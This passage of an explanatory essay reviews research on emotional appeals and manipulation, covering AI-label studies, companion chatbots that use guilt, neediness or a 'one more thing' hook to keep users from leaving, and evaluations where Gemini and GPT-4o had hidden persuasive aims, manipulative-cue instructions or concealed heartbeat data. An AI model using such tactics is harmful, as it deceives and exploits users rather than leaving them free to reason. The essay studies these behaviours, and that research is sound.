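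A warning about manipulation doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of seeming manipulative, because it might distract people or make them distrust everything they read next. It can also give them accurate information about the speaker, which would make it sensible to trust the speaker less. Giving the same warning before a calm message as well as an emotional one can help separate these effects. If agreement falls equally for both messages, the warning has probably caused general distrust. If it falls only for the emotional one, people are more likely to be reacting to the tactic.

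### An experiment that could settle it

For the measles campaign, researchers could ask parents about vaccines a week before sending the letters, so that the questions don't influence how parents read them. They would then randomly assign parents to five groups. Four groups would receive letters containing the same facts, written in either a calm or an emotional style, with or without a warning. The fifth would receive a letter about something else. The warning would have to be true whether it came with the calm letter or the emotional one, such as "Organisations sometimes choose words and stories to play on parents' feelings."

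Afterwards, the researchers would ask separately about trust in the authority, trust in the figures and support for the vaccine. Suppose the warning lowers trust in the authority among parents who read the emotional letter. The invented numbers below show two possible results for support, in percentage points above the group that read about something else.

| Letter | Only the speaker suffers | The claim suffers too |
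|---|---|---|
| Calm | +5 | +5 |
| Calm, with warning | +5 | +5 |
| Emotional | +7 | +7 |
| Emotional, with warning | +7 | +2 |

In the right-hand column, suspicion costs the emotional letter five points of support, but the letter doesn't backfire.

The experiment would need to be large because the researchers have to compare the warning's effect on the emotional letter with its effect on the calm one, and each effect is itself a difference. They would need about 780 parents per group, or roughly 3,900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.20 standard deviations between the two effects. Adjusting for the parents' earlier views would reduce that number somewhat.

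They should also ask again a month later. Parents might forget that the letter annoyed them and remember that measles can put a child in hospital, and any early loss of support could then disappear. Or they might remember the authority as manipulative long after forgetting the details. To find out, the authority could send every group the same plain letter about a different vaccine. If the parents who had received both the warning and the emotional letter found this new letter less believable than the other groups did, their distrust of the authority would have carried over to its next claim.

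## When a chatbot makes the emotional appeal

A chatbot's emotional appeals might fail to move people, since most assume it hasn't lived through anything. But they might work as well as a person's if readers respond to the words and give little thought to their source. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same text, telling some readers that a person wrote it and others that a chatbot did.

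### What an AI label changes

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but the shift was only about one point smaller with that label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance.

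These messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty if models write more personal, human-sounding appeals.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations. Their 1,500 British participants talked with a chatbot that used the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' research to argue for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label modelled on the European Union's design, and a third saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim of persuading them.

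| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label on its own didn't make the conversation seem more manipulative either. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

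Reading the instructions halved the chatbot's effect. Unlike in most of the studies of tearful and angry speakers, suspicion clearly reduced agreement with the claim as well as hurting opinions of the speaker. Compared with people who saw only the label, those who read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative, argued back more and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They weren't reliably angrier, which fits persuasion knowledge better than reactance. But they had also learned a good reason to trust the chatbot less, as people do from labels on sponsored posts. The chatbot argued from facts, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a machine's emotional appeals.

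### Sympathy and stories from a machine

People seem to respond less favorably to a message when they think an AI wrote it, especially if the message is emotional. *The AI-Authorship Effect*, by the marketing researchers Colleen Kirk and Julian Givi, reports seven preregistered experiments. Customers who believed an AI had written a company's emotional message were less loyal to the company and less inclined to praise it than those who believed a person had. The effect was weaker when the message was factual, when the AI had only edited it, or when the AI signed it.

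That last result suggests that people partly object to a machine's words passing for a person's feelings. But disclosing the use of AI doesn't always help. Newswise's *Do customers perceive AI written communications as less authentic* cites Google's "Dear Sydney" advertisement, which offended viewers even though it openly showed a father using AI to help his daughter write to her favourite Olympic athlete.

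People discount sympathy in a similar way. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every sympathetic reply and the researchers labelled each one at random as human or AI. People rated replies labelled human as more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected an AI had edited them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which AI replies generally made people feel more supported than human ones did, but not when people believed an AI had replied. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both. The AI's replies may have been just good enough to make up for people knowing that an AI wrote them.

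Readers may object partly to a lack of effort. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), many readers saw heavy AI use as a sign of laziness, and in emotionally significant messages they often saw it as a breach of what people expect from one another. In *Know Your Author* (2026), Todasco and Cesare asked 254 people to read a very short story. An AI label made no reliable difference to how much they enjoyed it, but people who thought the author had worked harder enjoyed it more. Readers of fiction don't expect the author to have lived through the events, which may be why the label mattered so little.

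Knowing who wrote a personal story can change how much people trust it. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read personal stories and then learned whether an AI had generated them. Some who learned that humans had written the stories said they trusted them more, and one reader said this was "because they were written by parents". In a group whose stories had mixed authorship, some readers found the stories less credible once they knew AI was involved, while others still considered the perspectives valid.

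Most of this research measures loyalty, perceived empathy or trust, not whether an emotional appeal changes fewer minds when people know it came from a machine. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier studies, describes a vaccine study in which people preferred messages attributed to human authorities, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to messages labelled as AI-written. But that comparison can't separate doubts about AI from respect for a public agency, and people can dislike a message that persuades them. The survey also cites an experiment in which an AI label made arguments less persuasive, so not all results for labels are as reassuring as those of Gallegos and colleagues.

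If a health authority admitted using AI to draft its measles letters, the statistics letter would probably be only slightly less persuasive. Leo's story could lose more of its effect, because parents might wonder whether Leo exists. The authority could reduce that doubt by having the AI retell a documented case and telling parents it had done so.

### Pleas from companion apps

People can respond to a chatbot's pleas even when they know it is a machine. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Most of these apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases, so their makers gain when users stay longer.

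The researchers collected 1,200 chatbot replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with the chatbot, and then send a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used at least one emotional tactic to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never did this, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

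De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with American adults. The sample sizes they report add up to 3,458, although their abstract gives 3,300. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five tactics taken from the apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

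| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint: pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure: complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |

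All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the polite farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the hook. It is so large partly because people sent almost no messages after the polite farewell. After the hook, they sent about three more messages and stayed about 82 seconds longer.

The comparison also makes the tactics look more effective, because the polite farewell closed the conversation by wishing people a calm and peaceful day, while the other replies gave them something to answer. People could only find out what Jessie's "one more thing" was by writing back. An ordinary question about their plans for the evening might have kept some of them talking too.

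De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people sent short retorts. They found no role for guilt or enjoyment. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year might well feel guilty about leaving. These links are also only correlations, because they come from a mediation analysis.

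The conversations support part of this account. The researchers read 250 in which people wrote again after a tactic. Everyone who received the hook showed curiosity. A third of those whose arm Jessie "grabbed" reacted negatively, for example by calling it a "weirdo". Across all five tactics, three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, so much of the extra engagement was people trying to leave. Yet 43% were polite, such as the person who offered to talk to the arm-grabbing chatbot again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

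Another 1,160 people chatted for five or 15 minutes, then received either the hook or a polite farewell. The hook worked about as well after five minutes as after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long acquaintance.

### How a plea can work now and cost later

In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app. A user said goodbye, and the chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of the same five tactics. Participants rated how manipulative the reply was and said whether they would stop using the app and whether they would criticise it to others.

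Every tactic seemed more manipulative than the neutral reply. Only three of them made people reliably keener to quit.

| Reply | Wish to quit the app (0–100) | Intention to criticise it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Hook | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Too soon | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Pressure | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Neediness | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 |

Restraint and neediness also made people more likely to think the company was liable and deserved to be sued. "You're leaving already?" raised perceived liability slightly, but with 20 comparisons between tactics and the neutral reply, one result that weak could easily be due to chance.

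People can therefore recognise manipulation and not mind it much. The hook is a polite request for only a minute of the user's time. De Freitas and colleagues' mediation analysis nevertheless indicated that perceived manipulation increased the wish to quit even after the hook, although the hook didn't increase that wish at all. As with the angry speaker in the trade experiment, the analysis may have found a loss that didn't occur.

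Restraint, in which the chatbot pretends to grab a user who is leaving, can lengthen a chat but reduce later use. It kept people in the chat about 47 seconds longer than a polite farewell did. If a typical user chats for 20 minutes a day, that is about 4% of a day's use, so the company loses more time than it gains if the tactic makes more than four users in 100 skip the next day. It loses far more if users delete the app. A company that measures only the length of each session would miss these losses because it wouldn't count skipped visits.

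The participants in the final experiment only read about the app, and saying they would quit had no consequences for them. Nobody followed the same people after the plea to see whether they came back. The "one more thing" hook might also become annoying with repetition, especially if what follows is never worth hearing.

### Fear, guilt and blame in Gemini's arguments

Keeping someone in a conversation is easier than changing what they believe. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied the beliefs of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of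 swaying them towards one side.

In half of the conversations, Gemini had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and maligning other groups. In the other half, it had only the goal and an order not to deceive. A second language model then checked Gemini's replies about public policy for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it did not.

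Telling Gemini to manipulate people more than tripled the number of replies containing manipulative cues, but made little difference to opinions about policy. Among people who initially opposed the side they were about to hear, 49% switched after talking to the Gemini told to manipulate, 46% after talking to the one given only a goal, and 31% after reading the cards. The gap between the two versions of Gemini could be chance.

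For supplements it was larger, with 55% switching under the manipulative instructions and 41% with only the goal, compared with 46% for the cards. But the researchers didn't count cues in those conversations, and the order not to deceive may have made the version with only a goal less persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual cues in the policy conversations. People changed their beliefs less often when Gemini had used fear or guilt, and more often when it had maligned other groups or cast doubt on the information around them. This is only weak evidence that fear and guilt backfire or that maligning other groups works.

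As with the strategies in Chen, Kalla and Le's conversations, nobody assigned the cues at random, and Gemini may have used fear when a person resisted. Suppose it talks to 100 open-minded people, of whom 60 will change their minds whatever it does, and 100 stubborn people, of whom 20 will. If it uses fear on 20 of the open-minded people and 60 of the stubborn ones, 30% of the people it uses fear on will change their minds, compared with 47% of the rest. Fear would appear to make persuasion less likely even though it had no effect. Maligning could look effective for a similar reason, if Gemini mostly criticised groups that the person had already complained about.

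Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. Eight cues and four outcomes give up to 32 correlations to test, and one or two would probably seem significant even if no cue mattered. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for this because they meant the analysis to be exploratory. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

The cues were hard to identify. The checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set chosen to include difficult ones. The definition of a fear cue covers exaggerated or invented dangers. An accurate warning that measles can kill might not count, so the correlation for fear is of little use to a health authority considering an honest fear appeal. A better experiment would randomly assign each conversation one cue or none.

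### Spotting tactics doesn't predict belief change

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,035 conversations in which people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for instance about loneliness or investing. In most versions, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim and told it to use manipulative tactics, including fear, guilt and pity. Some aims were beneficial and others were harmful, such as making the person more dependent on AI. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by an average of about 16 points out of 100.

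The researchers then applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts. The results barely correlated with how far the person's belief moved (between −.02 and .04). A general rating of how persuasive the conversation was had a slightly stronger correlation, at .14.

The tactics may still have worked, because Shen and colleagues compared detected manipulation with the size of the change, whatever its direction. If a guilt trip turned a 10-point move away from the model's aim into a 10-point move towards it, the size would be the same and the analysis would miss the effect. Human judges also often disagreed about which tactic a reply contained.

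The aim the model was given did matter. A harmful aim doubled the odds that people would move towards the harmful belief. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have done so, about 46 would have when the model had a harmful aim. The researchers assigned the aims at random, so this is better evidence of cause than a correlation with tactics the model happened to use.

### Adapting to a user's heartbeat

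A human speaker can soften the next sentence after seeing a listener flinch, while a chatbot usually has only the listener's words to go on. A headset or watch could also give it physical signs of the listener's reaction. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on changes in their heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

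Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position 53% of the time with the signals and 26% without.

These are large differences from a very small study, and they don't show that the chatbot could read emotions. The signals always came with instructions to adapt, and the other conversations had neither. Giving the model the same instructions with a different person's heartbeat would show whether the signals mattered. The chatbot's style of argument also changed. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% without them, so it may simply have sounded more sure of itself.

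After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage of having the signals shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. There was no matching change in how far their opinions moved. This looks like another case in which people think less of the speaker but not of the claim, but the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so fatigue or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings. Wei and colleagues had only 24 participants, so they could easily have missed an effect on opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who had 1,500 participants and assigned disclosure at random, found that it did make the claim less convincing.

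Their participants could read the chatbot's instructions and then watch for the tactic. People in the headset had less information. One knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

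## When an emotional appeal really is manipulative

Someone who can't tell what a chatbot is doing with their heartbeat is poorly placed to judge whether it is manipulating them. Audiences can also wrongly suspect human speakers of manipulation, or fail to notice it. Viewers may think a mother is faking when she cries on television because her son nearly died of measles. Readers may see no trick in a leaflet that calmly quotes satisfied customers, even if the remedy it advertises doesn't work.

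Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what manipulation is, and philosophers don't agree on one. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. People can easily confuse the two because they mostly use "manipulative" as a criticism. A health authority and an opponent of vaccination may each judge whether the authority's letter is manipulative by whether they support its cause.

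### Five accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is commonly defined as influence that bypasses reason, but this definition is hard to apply to emotional appeals. Read narrowly, it covers only cases like a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it at all. (Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well.) Hardly any emotional appeal would qualify, because a parent who reads a frightening letter still thinks about what to do. If the definition is widened to include every non-rational influence, it covers too much. Dressing up for a job interview would count as manipulation, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of what somebody is like on other days. We could count some emotional appeals as rational, but then we would need to know which ones, which is what the definition was meant to tell us.

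Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This view fits the common image of a puppeteer pulling strings, and it explains why people worry about websites that hold more information about them than they realise.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) objects that some manipulation is plain to see, and borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Mike thinks New York is dangerous and doesn't want his daughter Janice to go there. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she cancels the trip out of guilt, even though she may know what he is doing.

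A defender of the hidden-influence view could answer that if Janice couldn't resist, Mike coerced her, and if she could, she just acted on a bad reason. But "coerced" seems too strong for what Mike did, and acting on a bad reason that someone deliberately pressed on you sounds a lot like being manipulated. Klenk also points out that the view has an odd consequence: if a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the salesman hasn't manipulated him, even though he did exactly what he would have done to a more trusting customer.

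Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This is probably the most useful account for emotional appeals, because the test is whether a feeling is appropriate rather than whether the message arouses one.

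Supporters of this approach disagree about whose standards count. Noggle says manipulators try to produce a state of mind that they themselves consider faulty, while others say it must actually be faulty. Nagging is also a problem for the account, since a teenager who pesters a parent for a phone needn't give the parent any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle replied in 2025 that people who give in to such pressure do make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgement. That may be true of some parents, but others could reasonably decide that it is worth buying the phone to end the pestering.

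Klenk sees manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reason to do so. Manipulators may still care very much whether such reasons exist. A father who bribes a toddler to put on a coat knows that it is cold outside, but he uses the bribe because it works. Klenk suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible, so on his account, calling something manipulative doesn't automatically condemn it.

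In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) called an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice. Sunstein's later *Defining Manipulation* (2025) shifts the emphasis to respect, defining manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", though he adds in the abstract that no single definition covers every case. Both definitions require a great deal of judgement, and reasonable people will disagree about how much reflection is sufficient and what respect requires.

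### Fear of a real danger

A parent who reads that measles can kill a child and feels nothing has arguably not grasped the danger. Fear is an appropriate response to a real danger, and a message that arouses it can convey a reason to act as well as motivate people to do so.

In *Appeal to fear in health care*, Simpson (2017) describes the fear appeal as a short argument: X is something to fear, so do Y to prevent it. Simpson calls the appeal valid (logicians would say "sound") when the facts are true and fallacious when they aren't. Tobacco kills about half of long-term smokers, and quitting lengthens their lives, so a warning that frightens them into quitting is valid. A warning that vaccination causes autism has the same form and could be just as frightening, but it is fallacious because vaccines don't cause autism.

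An appeal to fear can be manipulative even when its facts are true, if it causes more fear than the danger warrants. Sunstein imagines officials warning people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit. If the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the warning is accurate, but the increase is only two deaths per 100,000 people. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves lives across a large population.

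Sunstein is less concerned about loss frames, because people who read one can still weigh the overall effects. He makes an exception for loss frames that serve the speaker at the audience's expense. For example, after a new American regulation on overdrafts, some banks urged customers to "STAY PROTECTED" by opting in to an overdraft service that was costly to use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic smoking warnings, such as photographs of diseased lungs, don't seem obviously manipulative. They can look like purely emotional appeals, because most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous and may learn nothing new from them. But people can know a fact and give it far too little weight, which is probably why the pictures don't seem manipulative. If a picture brings a smoker's fear closer to what the danger deserves, it has improved the smoker's state of mind by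 Noggle's standards.

A parent's fear of measles can be fitting whether or not the vaccine works, so defending the fear letter also requires its last sentence, "The vaccine stops it", to be true. Even if emotions contain judgements about what matters, as some philosophers believe, Sunstein thinks a manipulator can trigger them in a way that discourages people from examining those judgements.

### Testing the accounts on the measles letters

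Suppose parents also receive a fifth letter, from a campaigner against vaccination. It tells the true story of a child who had a serious reaction to a vaccine. The campaigner knows that such reactions happen to one child in 100,000 but leaves the figure out, hoping parents will think they are common.

The table gives one reasonable reading of these philosophers' accounts, since none of them has judged the letters. It uses the strict version of bypassing reason and assumes that parents know the health authority wants them to book.

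| Letter | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) | Disrespects deliberation (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | No | No | No | Depends on motive | No |
| Leo's story | No | Probably not | If meant to exaggerate the risk | Depends on motive | Probably not |
| Fear | No | No | If meant to cause excessive fear | Depends on motive | Borderline |
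| Guilt with a command | No | No | If meant to cause undeserved guilt | Depends on motive | Probably |
| Rare vaccine reaction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Klenk's column has the strangest result. Suppose the health authority tries out all four letters and sends whichever fills the most appointments, without caring whether it gives parents a reason to vaccinate. If the statistics letter wins, sending it is manipulative on Klenk's account, even though it contains only a true and relevant figure. It would not be manipulative for another authority to send the same letter because it wants parents to understand the benefit, though parents couldn't tell the difference by reading it.

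The accounts disagree most about the guilt letter. On the hidden-influence view it isn't manipulative, because nobody could miss the reproach. On Noggle's view we have to decide whether the guilt is deserved, a moral question that no experiment can answer. The encyclopedia suggests that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation. Refusing a vaccine for no good reason and then infecting a newborn might deserve some guilt. But the letter also reaches parents whose child can't have the vaccine for medical reasons, and "you will have let it happen" is unfair to them. An authority that knows this and sends the letter to everyone is at least reckless with those parents' feelings.

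Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. By that standard, "You must book the appointment today" is fairly weak pressure, unless parents think the authority can punish them for refusing.

The campaigner's letter counts as manipulative on every account except strict bypassing, which excludes it because parents do reason about the story, although from a badly chosen example. Sunstein's *Manipulation* gives a similar case, in which a seller of a natural pain remedy truthfully cites "dozens of satisfied customers" although there is no evidence that the remedy helps anyone. Sunstein calls this deception without lying.

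The verdicts change if the story comes from the child's own mother, who sincerely believes that such reactions are common. She may mislead parents just as badly, but she isn't hiding anything and wants to give them what she thinks is a good reason. Neither Klenk nor Noggle (1996) would therefore call her a manipulator. A philosopher who looks only at whether the resulting belief is faulty might, but it seems better to say that she is mistaken.

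The same test applies to Leo's story. If nine days in hospital is unusual for a child with measles, and the authority hopes that parents will think it typical, the authority is doing what the campaigner did, though for a better cause.

### Whether a good cause excuses it

A manipulative letter could still be the right one to send. The encyclopedia describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. If her friend Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision, he seems justified, though another way would have been better. Many philosophers accept something like the view that manipulation is usually wrong to some degree, but that a sufficiently important reason can outweigh the wrong.

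The health authority's excuse for manipulation would be saving lives. That excuse works only if the manipulation achieves something that an honest letter wouldn't. In the evidence on guilt, appeals that blamed people had less effect on average than appeals that didn't, so an authority that sends the guilt letter may be doing something questionable for no gain.

Sunstein adds that manipulators often know less than they think about the lives of the people they steer, which is a reason to inform people and let them choose. This reason is weaker than usual for measles, because the choice also affects other people's children. He also says that everyone expects some manipulation from a car advertisement or an election campaign, but governments have to meet a stricter standard when they deal with citizens. Consent can make manipulation acceptable, as when a smoker asks for help in any form that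 works, but parents haven't asked the authority to play on their guilt.

### What makes a campaign seem manipulative

Philosophers' criteria would matter more in practice if audiences used them too. Dekker (2024) tested this in *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology co-supervised by Klenk. Dekker invented a campaign that used social norms to change how people use energy, and collected 100 usable responses from Dutch citizens. The campaign came from either the government or an energy company, and either gave reasons for its goal or didn't.

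Respondents rated how manipulative the campaign seemed, and how much it seemed to bypass rational thought, hide its influence, trick people, or show indifference to giving them reasons. The ratings for bypassing rational thought and indifference predicted how manipulative the campaign seemed. The ratings for trickery and hidden influence did not, although people often mentioned them when they described manipulation in their own words. It made no difference whether the government or the company was behind the campaign.

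This seems to support Klenk's account as a description of what people object to. But people found the campaign without reasons more indifferent without finding it more manipulative, as they should have if indifference made them suspicious. People who disliked the campaign may have rated it badly on everything, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest rise in suspicion. Dekker also measured bypassing with only two questions and used a convenience sample of mostly well-educated people. The campaign wasn't an emotional appeal either, so people may judge a frightening or tearful message differently.

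The result for covertness is also hard to interpret because people can report only the hidden influence they have noticed or suspect. If a campaign hides its influence perfectly, people will rate it low on both covertness and manipulation, so a survey won't detect the hidden influence.

Other cues that make audiences suspect a speaker have little to do with any of the philosophical accounts, because they don't make an influence hidden, careless or misleading. People in the climate experiments found a woman less sincere when her face was sad, and people judge nudges more harshly when the nudges serve their political opponents' goals.

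### Sincere distress and smooth deception

Audiences can mistake sincere distress for a ploy. If a mother cries on television because her son nearly died of a disease, her sadness suits what happened, and she isn't hiding how she hopes viewers will respond. She also meets the political theorist Keith Dowding's suggested condition that persuaders appeal only to emotions they share. Viewers who dismiss her miss whatever she could have told them about the disease.

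A sincere emotional appeal can still be manipulative. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but Manne thinks she is manipulating them anyway. Someone in real distress can likewise use it to get their way without admitting this to themselves.

Audiences can also miss deception that looks like plain information. In one of Sunstein's examples, a hotel makes no emotional appeal but advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out compulsory fees that add another $90. In the British experiments, language models told to argue from facts made more false claims, and participants had no easy way to identify them. In *Epilogue*, Sunstein (2025) counts hidden influences among the worse cases of manipulation, and they are also the least likely to draw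 complaints.

How people would feel if they knew all the facts is a better test than their first impression. Sunstein writes that manipulation often leaves people feeling justifiably betrayed once they learn the truth. Parents who discovered that the vaccine reaction happens to one child in 100,000 would have good reason to feel used by the campaigner. If they looked into the crying mother's story and found that her son had been as ill as she said, they might wish they had been kinder. The test isn't perfect, because people can feel betrayed without good reason, but it depends more on the facts than on the speaker's manner.

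### Where rules for AI draw the line

Lawmakers can't ban everything that counts as manipulation under these accounts. Sunstein argued in 2015 that manipulation is so common, and often so harmless, that regulating all of it would not be worthwhile.

As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI from influencing people through "subliminal techniques" or by exploiting their vulnerabilities, but only where this leads to "significant harm" or probably would. The ban on subliminal techniques reflects the ideas of bypassing reason and hidden influence. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is closer to the philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 account, in which manipulators deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. The harm requirement doesn't come from any of the five accounts, which all allow that manipulation can leave a person better off. The European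 Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results.

The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta now refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas in publications such as model cards, which describe a released model, and model specs, which set out how a model should behave. To test Gemini, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation as working by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason, which can involve exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Their definition combines the idea of bypassing reason with Noggle's account, which they cite. They also hold that the process of manipulation always does some harm, whatever its result, because it fails to respect the person's ability to think for themselves, whereas Klenk and Sunstein would leave open whether it is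 always harmful.

"Deliberately" is a difficult word to apply to software. Suppose a company lets an algorithm test thousands of messages and keep the ones that hold users' attention longest. It could end up using guilt trips that nobody planned. We could say that manipulation needs no intention, or that the algorithm only does something similar to manipulating. Klenk's account offers another answer, because a system designed without concern for users' reasons is careless in the way he describes. Designers who took too little care to prevent this might then be responsible for it.

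These standards give different results for the companion chatbot's "Please don't leave, I need you!" The plea is open, so it isn't hidden influence. If the chatbot has no needs, the plea encourages a false belief and guilt that doesn't fit the situation, which makes it manipulative by Noggle's standards. It would also count under the definition used to test Gemini if the chatbot, or its maker, was deliberately playing on the user's guilt. But it may take only a minute of the user's time, which is hardly significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society, which a rule based on harm to each user could miss.

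The number of manipulative cues in Gemini's replies didn't consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so testing for manipulative tactics can't replace testing for their effects. A regulator who counted guilt trips would learn little about the harm they did. Looking only for harm, however, would miss every attempt that failed.
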